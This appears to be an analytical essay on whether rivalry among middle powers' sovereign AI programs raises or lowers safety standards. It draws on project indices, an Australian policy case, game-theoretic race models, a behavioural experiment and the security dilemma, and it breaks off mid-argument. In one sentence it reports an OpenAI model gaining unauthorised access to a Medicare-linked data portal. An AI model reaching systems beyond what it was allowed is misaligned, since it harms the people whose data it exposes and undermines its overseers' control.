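# Does competition between middle powers' AI programs raise or lower safety standards?

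## Middle powers, their AI programs and what counts as a safety standard

In debates about artificial intelligence, a middle power is a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) but still has influence as a market, rule-maker or supplier. All the frontier developers are now in the United States or China, so the middle powers range from the European Union, Japan and India to the United Arab Emirates and Kenya. Dozens of them now spend public money on their own AI computing, models and companies, and to some extent they compete for investment and for the status of regional hub. People disagree about whether this competition raises or lowers the safety standards that AI companies meet. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because people use "middle power", "sovereign AI" and "safety standard" in several senses.

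### Who counts as a middle power

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines middle powers by their position relative to frontier AI developers. A government with a frontier developer in its country can license it, tax it, or set conditions before training ends. A middle power encounters the model later, when someone sells or uses it there. The paper counts a country as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks and on which others build products) with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations, a threshold taken from California's Senate Bill 53.

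France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates of their computing put both companies below the line as of July 2026. One big training run could take either country out of the group. The line is also based on the computing used to make a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The United Kingdom is hard to classify because Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is a London laboratory with an American parent company. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives Britain as DeepMind's home country. Schwab and colleagues keep Britain among the middle powers, which makes sense if the parent company counts as the developer.

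Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. They look variously at military strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies and how a state describes itself. In AI policy, the London think tank Chatham House uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it. The economist Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), includes all middle-income countries and all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, except the United States and China. A narrower usage covers only the most advanced economies outside those two. Schwab and colleagues rejected it because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample. Someone who studied only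 rich countries would miss those drafts and might well conclude that middle powers are laxer than they are.

### What the programs buy

A sovereign AI program is a government-backed project to build national AI computing, models or data so that the country depends less on foreign suppliers. It is a form of industrial policy, in which a government uses subsidies, procurement, tax breaks and rules to build up a chosen domestic industry. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of such projects outside the United States and China. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 59 percent of them are infrastructure, meaning data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give local users computing time. Another 32 percent build or adapt models, and 9 percent build national datasets or data-sharing platforms.

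The projects in the index differ enormously in size. Abu Dhabi has a government cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for shared servers that African researchers can use. In South Korea, a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) from scratch, using up to 1,536 Nvidia chips over about 73 days.

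Much of what is called "sovereign" AI depends on foreign technology. Stanford HAI's *The commercial landscape of AI sovereignty offerings* criticizes the use of the term for everything from national language models to chip factories and rules on where data must be stored. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range of strategies for making independent decisions, well short of self-sufficiency. The evidence supports this looser definition. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and many national models are adaptations of foreign ones. Governments that build their own data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies usually still use American chips.

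### Why governments want them

CNAS names four motives, which often overlap: security, economic growth, culture and language, and autonomy from the United States and China. Chatham House gives examples of each. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI models serve local languages. Canada presents its public supercomputers as a driver of growth. Several governments worry about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data, even if it is stored abroad.

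The fear of losing access became much more concrete in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American frontier developer, to block all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They doubt that more than a handful of states can train their own frontier models, but think it is feasible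 to control where models run and on whose data.

A government that fears being cut off by Washington would want its own data centre even if no other middle power had one. Rivalry between middle powers comes in mainly with the economic motive. Vietnam aims to be among the top four countries in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, for AI research and applications by 2030. Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore each want to be a leading AI hub, and South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers. These goals are about rank, so one country can rise only if another falls.

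### How big the wave is

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts one sovereign AI project in January 2023 and 184, in 67 countries, by mid-2026. Governments added 41 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024 but fewer than the 51 added in the previous six months. Infrastructure made up 80 percent of the projects added in the first half of 2026, up from 62 percent in the half-year before.

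Many countries back AI projects, but 40 percent of them back only one. Ten countries account for nearly 40 percent of all projects, and India has the most, with 11. Disclosed investment is even more concentrated, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for almost two-thirds of it.

The curve is steep partly because of how CNAS counts projects. Its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes only projects that were announced by a government or became active on or after 1 December 2022, so the curve had to start near zero, although older facilities can enter through later AI upgrades. The funding thresholds are low, at $2 million of public money for infrastructure and $250,000 for models or data. Announced projects count even if nothing has been built, and the investment totals mix promises with spending. The compilers also seem to be adding older projects they had missed. Pablo Chavez,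 one of the three compilers, wrote in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, on consensusdrift, that the first edition, from April 2026, had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. The August edition has 45 more, which is more than governments launched in the whole first half of the year.

The surge is still real, but the 67 governments acting at once may all be reacting to the same dependence rather than racing each other. CNAS also excludes purely regulatory measures from the index, so it shows how much governments are building but nothing about the safety rules that apply to what they build.

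### Four parts of a safety standard

A country's safety standard for AI has four parts that can be measured separately. Binding law is the set of duties that carry a legal penalty if breached. Developers' practice is what companies do whether or not a law requires it, such as testing a model before release and publishing the results. Capacity to evaluate means that somebody outside the companies can test a model competently. This is usually a national safety institute, a state body that looks for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Power to act means that somebody can delay the release, order a fix or impose a fine after a bad result.

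A country can raise one of these while lowering another, as Australia did within about a week. In late November 2025, the Australian Department of Industry committed A$29.9 million to a new AI Safety Institute, which increased the country's capacity to evaluate AI. On 2 December, the government published its National AI Plan and dropped its planned mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. In *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, the legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a major reversal. The guardrails had never come into force, so existing law did not weaken, but Australia lost the binding law it would otherwise have had. The plan's safety chapter, the Australian Department of Industry's *Keep Australians safe*, describes an institute that tests, advises and shares information, while existing regulators keep the power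 to enforce. This arrangement is normal, since almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues examined can act on what they find.

Whether Australia lowered its standards in 2025 therefore depends on whether we count institutes, which would suggest progress, or bills, which would suggest retreat.

### What would have happened anyway

Competition between middle powers caused a rise or fall in safety standards only if the change would not have happened without it. For example, a country that dropped an AI safety bill might have done so even if it were the only middle power, still facing the United States, China and its own companies. In that case, competition with other middle powers did not cause the decision.

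At least four other causes can produce the same fall in standards, and one is American pressure. Coyle accuses the United States of using its control of key infrastructure to punish those who act against its interests, and cites its visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former European Commissioner. A government might soften a law to avoid that treatment, whatever its neighbours do.

The race between the United States and China is a separate cause, because here middle powers fear the two leaders as rivals rather than each other. Coyle argues that talk of an arms race makes other governments feel they must choose a side. It may also persuade them that there is no time for rules.

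Domestic lobbying is another factor, often by or for a national champion, a company that its government supports as the country's contender in AI. In a 2024 collection on industrial policy, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, described how France, Germany and Italy resisted strict requirements on foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models) in the EU's AI Act. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha reportedly encouraged them. This case is hard to classify as either lobbying or competition, because the lobbyists' argument was about Europe's ability to compete. The rivals they had in mind were therefore outside Europe, and presumably most were American.

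A delay may simply mean that the rules were not ready. A law may depend on unfinished technical standards or on an authority that has no staff. The EU has repeatedly delayed putting its AI Act into effect, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a delay is due to lack of preparation or is meant to please industry.

Australia's 2025 reversal shows how hard it is to choose among these explanations. The government said that existing, largely technology-neutral law already covered most of the risks. Its plan also mentioned reducing "regulatory friction" between countries and a technology deal with the United States that was still to be finalized. In a July 2026 speech published in the government's PM Transcripts, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia was serious about attracting frontier AI investment. Other middle powers want the same investors. Competition with them could have contributed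 to the reversal, but so could American pressure or a sincere belief in the existing laws. Even as he courted investors, Albanese promised new standards in the same speech, with legislation due in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

Rises in safety standards need the same scrutiny, and the most common alternative explanation for them may be an accident. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports Albanese's announcement that day that frontier companies operating in Australia will have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report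 incidents rapidly, and that a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) places the decision in the context of a string of hacking incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and others. If Parliament passes the legislation, Australia will have added binding law and power to act less than two years after it gave up the guardrails. The breach explains this change without rivalry with other middle powers as a cause.

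## When one more competitor makes a race more dangerous

Game theorists use formal models to study how one extra competitor affects safety. Cases like Australia's cannot show this directly, because we cannot observe what would have happened in 2025 with fewer countries in the race. The modelers specify what each competitor wants and can do, look for a set of choices that no competitor would want to change alone (a Nash equilibrium), and then add a competitor. Most of these models are about companies or states at the frontier, where by definition no middle power has a developer. Whether the results apply to middle powers depends largely on how far behind a newcomer can be and still affect the race.

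### The gap between the top two

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, introduced the model that later researchers keep returning to. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is equally bad for every team.

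The remaining parameter is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the top two matter. Call the gap between them Δ. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so the most it can get by overtaking is about s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worth it as long as e × s is no bigger than Δ. The winner's safety is therefore

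s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

The leader would lose the race if it were more cautious, and being any less cautious would add risk without any benefit. The formula does not include the capabilities of the third team or any team below it.

To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw the capabilities of n teams at random, evenly between 0 and μ. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the result compactly:

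Risk = 1 − μ / (e(n + 1)), if μ is no bigger than e.

If μ is greater than e, the formula has an extra term, (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n). With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is n/(n + 1), or 0.67 for two teams and 0.83 for five. The risk rises with more teams because random draws lie closer together as their number grows, which shrinks the average gap between the best and the second best. Reducing hostility to e = 0.5 lowers the risk to 0.42 for two teams and 0.67 for five.

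These averages are based on the assumption that a newcomer draws its capability from the same range as everyone else, so they don't show that every new AI program makes a disaster more likely. Under that assumption, a third team that joins two others has a two-in-three chance of ranking in the top two. No government that has just announced a national language model has a chance close to that.

### Entrants near the front and far from it

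Choosing the newcomer's capability by hand is more informative. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the two leading developers, both in the United States or China, have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The gap is 0.2, so the winner's safety is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 before a middle power enters.

| Entrant's capability | Gap between the top two | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
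| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |

The 60 percent in the first row comes entirely from the race between the leaders. Adding one entrant at 0.2, or fifty, does not raise it. An entrant at 0.8 halves the winner's safety even though it does not win. On this account, the number of sovereign AI projects is a poor guide to the danger at the frontier. A better guide is whether any of them is about to overtake the second-placed developer.

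A country at 0.2 also has no reason to reduce its precautions in this race. Even with none, it would score 0.2 against the leader's 0.5 and lose.

Distant followers are also harmless in a newer model with a quite different set-up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so the follower adds no risk while it is behind, even if it races. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races, while the leader runs to a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up.

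### What the gap rule leaves out

Several features of real sovereign AI programs do not fit the simple model, and most of them make distant countries matter more than the table shows.

A middle power can affect the front of the race without reaching it, through spillovers such as supplying computing, money or talent to another developer. If its help lifts the runner-up from 0.7 to 0.8, the winner's safety falls to 0.2, the same as if the country had entered at 0.8. If the same help lifts the leader from 0.9 to 1.0, the gap grows and safety rises to 0.6. So a data centre that a government builds for a foreign developer could matter more for safety than its own national model, and whether it raises or lowers safety depends on whether the leader or the runner-up uses it.

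Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, also help newcomers catch up. A country that could reach 0.2 alone might start at 0.6 with a downloaded model. But downloading brings it level with the publisher at best, so the gap at the front narrows only if the publisher is a leader or the newcomer improves the model considerably.

The leader will also choose the lower safety level if it mistakes an entrant at 0.2 for one at 0.8. Governments might therefore do some harm just by convincingly advertising their programs as world-class, but only if frontier developers take such announcements seriously, which seems doubtful in most cases.

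Middle powers may also run a smaller race against each other, such as for a regional market. Two countries at 0.30 and 0.25 are too far behind to affect the frontier race but close to one another, and with e = 0.5 the winner's safety in their own race would be only 0.1. The model's payoffs fit this case badly, since a flawed regional product would not ruin everybody, but it is still plausible that these countries would cut corners to beat each other.

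The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption in a model of two states developing a dangerous military technology. The winner's precautions count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. When neither state knows its own capability, this multiplies the level of precautions by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). With equal shares and e = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.75, so both states cut their precautions by a quarter. They do so because each state still bears the full burden of its own caution but now gets only part of the benefit. If a trailing country's models can do serious damage, its program can therefore affect safety long before it catches up with the leaders.

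### A model in which two rivals are the worst case

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) challenges the view that more competitors at the front make things worse. In its model, each player decides how loosely to restrict a technology. A looser technology is stronger in the contest, but beyond some unknown threshold it destroys everyone, and the loosest player's choice determines whether that happens. A single developer would be fairly careful, two rivals are the most reckless, and further rivals make everyone more careful.

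The reason is that a small loosening is less likely to win the contest when there are many opponents, while the player's own loss from a catastrophe stays the same however many others share it. When risk rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is

1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)],

where N is the number of players, π is the value of winning to the keenest player (as a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe), and α measures how strongly the contest rewards an advantage. With π = 0.1 and α = 3, the risk is 6.7 percent for two players and 6.1 percent for three.

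That small improvement disappears if the newcomer values winning more than the others do. If the third player values winning at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the risk jumps to 22 percent, because the others try to keep up with the most reckless player. A government that treats AI as a matter of national survival could be that player.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a case in which extra teams make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting (a maximum μ of 5, with e = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others. At μ = 1, the same increase in teams raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent.

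Polborn's result is a good reason not to assume that more competitors always mean more danger. It is less useful for most middle powers, because all players in the model are equally able and differ only in how much they want to win. The model therefore doesn't cover a country that is far behind, and the gap rule is a better guide for that case.

### Fragmentation and the cautious entrant

More firms do increase the danger in a later paper that Polborn co-wrote, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster once it arrives.

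When the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, they do so because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar set of conditions from a model of investment timing and calls it the "suicide region". A catastrophe caused by others would hit governments too, but the argument also requires a real chance of winning, which most middle powers lack.

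The fragmentation result assumes a fixed pool of resources, but sovereign AI programs bring new public money, so they enlarge the pool as well as dividing it. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make development safer because there is enough for both speed and safety, but they raise the risk once the number of firms exceeds a critical number.

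Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that adding labs makes each lab race harder, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given research effort does not grow with the number of labs. If each lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down, but total risk still rises in the calibrated cases. Three racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a rule that binds them all. The 18 months is an input from a published scenario, so the ratio is more informative than either figure, though it also depends on the other assumptions.

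A middle power does not have to race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve matters in some environments, and UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland's public model as a similar idea. A developer that credibly commits to going slowly gives its rivals less reason to hurry. Gan is less hopeful, because when one lab restrains itself, its rivals slow down only partly and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

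Being far behind also limits a cautious entrant, because its restraint won't change rivals' plans if they never feared it. In the gap model with e = 0.5, a public laboratory would need a lead of 0.5 over the next team to win with complete safety, and no middle power is close to having one. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common-rule pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because no lab could then get ahead. A middle power well behind the frontier does not bring this about by publishing its own work while the leaders keep theirs private.

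Sharing the prize looks more promising in theory. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to the gap model, under which the winner gives away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the pledge is half the prize and every team values the donations as highly as winning. Effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With leaders at 0.9 and 0.7, safety doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. An entrant at 0.8 brings it back to 0.4, the same level as with neither the clause nor the entrant. The assumption about donations is generous, but a close entrant clearly lowers safety partly because of how much the loser gives up.

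### Launching too early, or waiting for someone else

Besides choosing how carefully to build, competitors choose when to release, which is a more realistic decision for a middle power that has adapted somebody else's model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can launch now or spend a period testing first. The firm that launches first keeps more of the market, but its launch reveals to everyone whether the product is safe.

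For example, suppose two firms each have a product with a one-in-five chance of being unsafe. A product earns 1 per period if safe and costs its firm 4.5 in liability if unsafe, so an immediate launch loses 0.1 on average (0.8 − 0.9). Assume that a period of testing would reveal any flaw, that both periods count equally, and that the two products' risks are independent. A firm that launches first keeps 65 percent of the market after its rival joins.

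If the rival waits, going first gains the firm 15 percentage points of market share in the second period, provided both products turn out safe. The probability of that is 0.64, so the expected gain is 0.096, slightly less than the expected loss of 0.1, and the firm waits. If the rival launches, the two split the market and the expected loss halves to 0.05. The firm would still give up 0.096 by waiting, so it launches too. Both firms waiting and both firms rushing are therefore equilibria, and Choi and colleagues attribute the rush to fear of missing out.

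Correlated risks make rushing more likely. If the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that both are safe rises to 0.8, and the gain from going first rises to 0.12. The firm then launches even if its rival waits. This matters for middle powers because many of their national models are adapted from foreign ones, and models adapted from the same original probably share flaws.

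The same correlation can hold firms back. When tests are poor and products are alike, a firm learns most about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's. Each firm then hopes the other will go first, and fewer launch than would be best for them jointly. Similarly, a country that lets its neighbours release first learns about safety from them, while the neighbours' public bears the risk. Which effect is stronger depends on how likely a product is to be unsafe. As that chance rises, firms in the model go from rushing to waiting, and eventually neither would launch in the first period even if the two cooperated.

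### Knowing where rivals stand

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two ignorant teams face a risk of 0.5, compared with 0.67 if all capabilities are public. A team that does not know whether it is close to a rival has less reason to take risks for a small advantage.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that whether public or private information is safer depends on how decisive a small lead is. When information is public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. The first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part in the outcome, so public information is safer in those races. It can be more dangerous than secrecy when the slightest lead settles the race. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public information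 becomes the more dangerous option at a decisiveness of about 6, on a scale where 0 means pure luck.

For middle powers this mostly favours openness, because the gap between them and the frontier is usually wide, and a wide gap is reassuring once everybody can see it. Fudenberg and Koh give another reason for openness. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

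Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races. In the late 1950s, the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, and had learned that the Soviets had 4. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but stayed out of a race that they clearly could not win. These cases are suggestive but hardly test the model. A state can build missiles quickly without building them unsafely, and fear of a rival's weapons involves a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps alarm another. The model also takes entry into the race as given, although whether to enter is the decision of most interest for middle powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that a fuller model would let states stay out, as most have done with nuclear weapons.

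### People playing the race game

Direct evidence on behaviour is scarce. The closest thing to a test is an online experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026), which analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff: 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival played Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average length was nine rounds.

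The company in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner or tied winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had played Unsafe. With a maximum of 90 percent and a race of average length, two players would expect 59 units each if both always chose Safe, compared with 6.8 if both always chose Unsafe. Even in that group, people often chose Unsafe.

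Neither of the paper's preregistered hypotheses was supported. Players facing a 90 percent maximum risk did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60 percent, and a separate measure of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis done after the fact.

The strongest of them concerns the opponent's last move, with a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002) in the fullest regression. When a player had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 83 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This pattern held across specifications and resembles the tit-for-tat play that researchers have long seen in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It is still a correlation, since both players' moves depend on what happened earlier in the race.

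The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is much weaker. Players tended to choose Unsafe more often the further behind they were, but the coefficient on a player's lead was significant in only one of the two full specifications (−0.296, p = 0.048). Without the control for a player's first-round choice, it was −0.238 (p = 0.113). The coefficient also applies only after both players have chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates combine to a slightly positive number, which would mean that players who were ahead took more risks.

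Applying these results to states requires further assumptions. The players were individuals, 44 percent of them South African, making choices alone on a website. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a country can suffer from an accident in another country's laboratory. No player started far behind. Most importantly, every player always had exactly one rival, so the experiment cannot show what an additional competitor does. The copying result is the most likely to apply to states. Players also tended to answer Safe with Safe, so governments that behaved this way would follow a neighbour's standards up as well as down.

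A proper test of the gap rule would add a third company that starts several steps back and compare those races with two-company ones. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players are language models, whose choices were more extreme than people's, so they are a poor stand-in for a cabinet deciding whether to delay a safety bill.

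## The security dilemma and military AI programs

States can end up in an arms race even when none of them wants to attack anyone. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how this happens and when it is worst. He wrote about navies, fortifications and nuclear missiles, and focused mainly on how many of them states build. Applying his argument to safety standards requires an extra step, because a country can build many weapons and still build them carefully.

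### Why defensive steps alarm others

Jervis defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state can protect itself make other states less safe. For example, before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. The British often overlooked that their own fleet could already cut off Germany's trade and colonies.

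Both sides would be better off if both showed restraint, but each fears being the only one to do so. Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest driver of the dilemma. A state that a surprise attack could destroy has to arm at the first ambiguous sign because, unlike a state that could survive a broken promise, it can't wait to see what its rivals do. He therefore expected a world of small states to suffer more from the dilemma than a world of large ones, which is a reason to take the dilemma seriously for the smaller middle powers.

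The severity of a security dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose a state needs 50 cents of defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If the rival spends an extra $100 million, the state can restore its security with $50 million, the rival responds with $25 million, and the increases keep shrinking until the total levels off at about $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, each response is larger than the last and the race has no natural end.

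It also matters whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If they do, a state can buy only the defensive kind and its neighbours can see that it has. Jervis combines the two conditions into four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors and arms races are likely | The dilemma exists, but states can often all be secure enough |
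| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and states have to watch for warning signs | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought that most of history resembles the top right of the table, and that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. This was partly because European leaders wrongly believed that attack had the advantage, when trenches and machine guns favoured defence. Jervis argues that if they had understood their weapons, they would have been in the safest of the four situations.

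### Where military AI fits, and where it doesn't

Military AI seems to belong in the top row. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are almost impossible to tell apart. Algorithms that optimise supply chains can also coordinate swarms of drones, so a state can easily hide military work behind civilian work. Inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and deployment patterns, which could expose trade secrets and military weaknesses.

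Vaynman and Volpe worry about the difficulty of telling military AI from civilian AI, whereas Jervis worried about telling offensive weapons from defensive ones. A national data centre raises both problems, because a neighbouring country cannot see whether the chips are being used to schedule hospital appointments or select targets, or, if they are selecting targets, whether the results will guide interceptors or bombers.

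Whether AI favours attack or defence is harder to judge, and probably depends on the use. Software that finds security flaws helps both attackers and the people who patch them. Automated air defence mostly helps the defender. For nuclear forces, James Fearon argues in the same collection that even very advanced AI would not make a disarming first strike reliable against a well-prepared opponent. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a state might attack early just because it fears that its rival is close to such a capability. A mistaken belief about military technology would then help cause a war, as it did in 1914.

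The security dilemma applies only to countries that see each other as military threats, and most middle powers don't. Canada, for example, has no reason to arm against Japan. The dilemma is plausible between India and Pakistan or Greece and Turkey, but these pairs account for a small share of sovereign AI programs.

Another passage in Jervis's article fits the typical sovereign AI program much better. He observed that countries lacking self-sufficiency try to secure the supplies they would need in wartime, and that they would no longer have this motive if an international authority could guarantee access. A government that builds a data centre because it fears losing access to American models is also securing a supply. Its neighbours have little reason to feel threatened and no obvious reason to loosen their own safety rules.

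### From rivalry to weaker standards

Even military rivals have some reason to be careful, since a faulty targeting system may hit their own troops. Rivalry can lower safety standards only if something weakens that caution or removes outside checks.

Of the ways military AI programs can lower safety standards, legal exemptions are the easiest to document. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies sell, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI treaty also excludes national defence. Under the EU law, a system that an army shares with civilian users must still comply in its civilian uses, but a system built only for a defence ministry can skip the risk management, documentation and human oversight that the Act requires for high-risk civilian systems.

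The EU had little authority to regulate military AI because its treaties leave national security to the member states, so competition between middle powers does not explain the AI Act's defence exemption. Outside the EU, a defence exemption often makes little difference because few AI rules are binding. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were in binding law. The EU exemption could matter more in future. If security fears push a government to move its national AI program into the defence ministry, the program can leave the Act's scope without Parliament voting to weaken the Act.

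Secrecy makes independent evaluation harder. Mueller lists concealment among the ways to protect AI facilities from a rival's attack, and a government that hides its facilities from a rival will usually hide them from independent evaluators too. He also notes that sharing technology and openness about its development may calm a rival but can help it attack. Some protective measures, such as backup capacity and better security, avoid this problem. They make AI infrastructure harder to disable but give its owner little offensive power, so they come close to the recognisably defensive weapons that Jervis hoped for.

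Hurried testing would most directly affect how developers work. Miles Brundage argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that fierce rivalry gives companies and countries a reason to cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already happening in commercial AI. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which states cannot tell how capable their rivals are, and thinks a faster, more transparent race might be more stable.

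Both focus mainly on the United States and China. It is plausible that military rivalry shortens testing in middle powers, but this is hard to check because militaries that keep a weapon secret also keep its test results secret.

### Does giving up regulation buy security?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the case for loosening safety rules on the grounds that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that this trade makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and that all three fail.

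Abiri argues that deregulation cannot produce a lasting lead because AI capabilities spread too quickly, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is decent evidence that leads on benchmarks are short-lived, although a benchmark gap is not the same as a military one.

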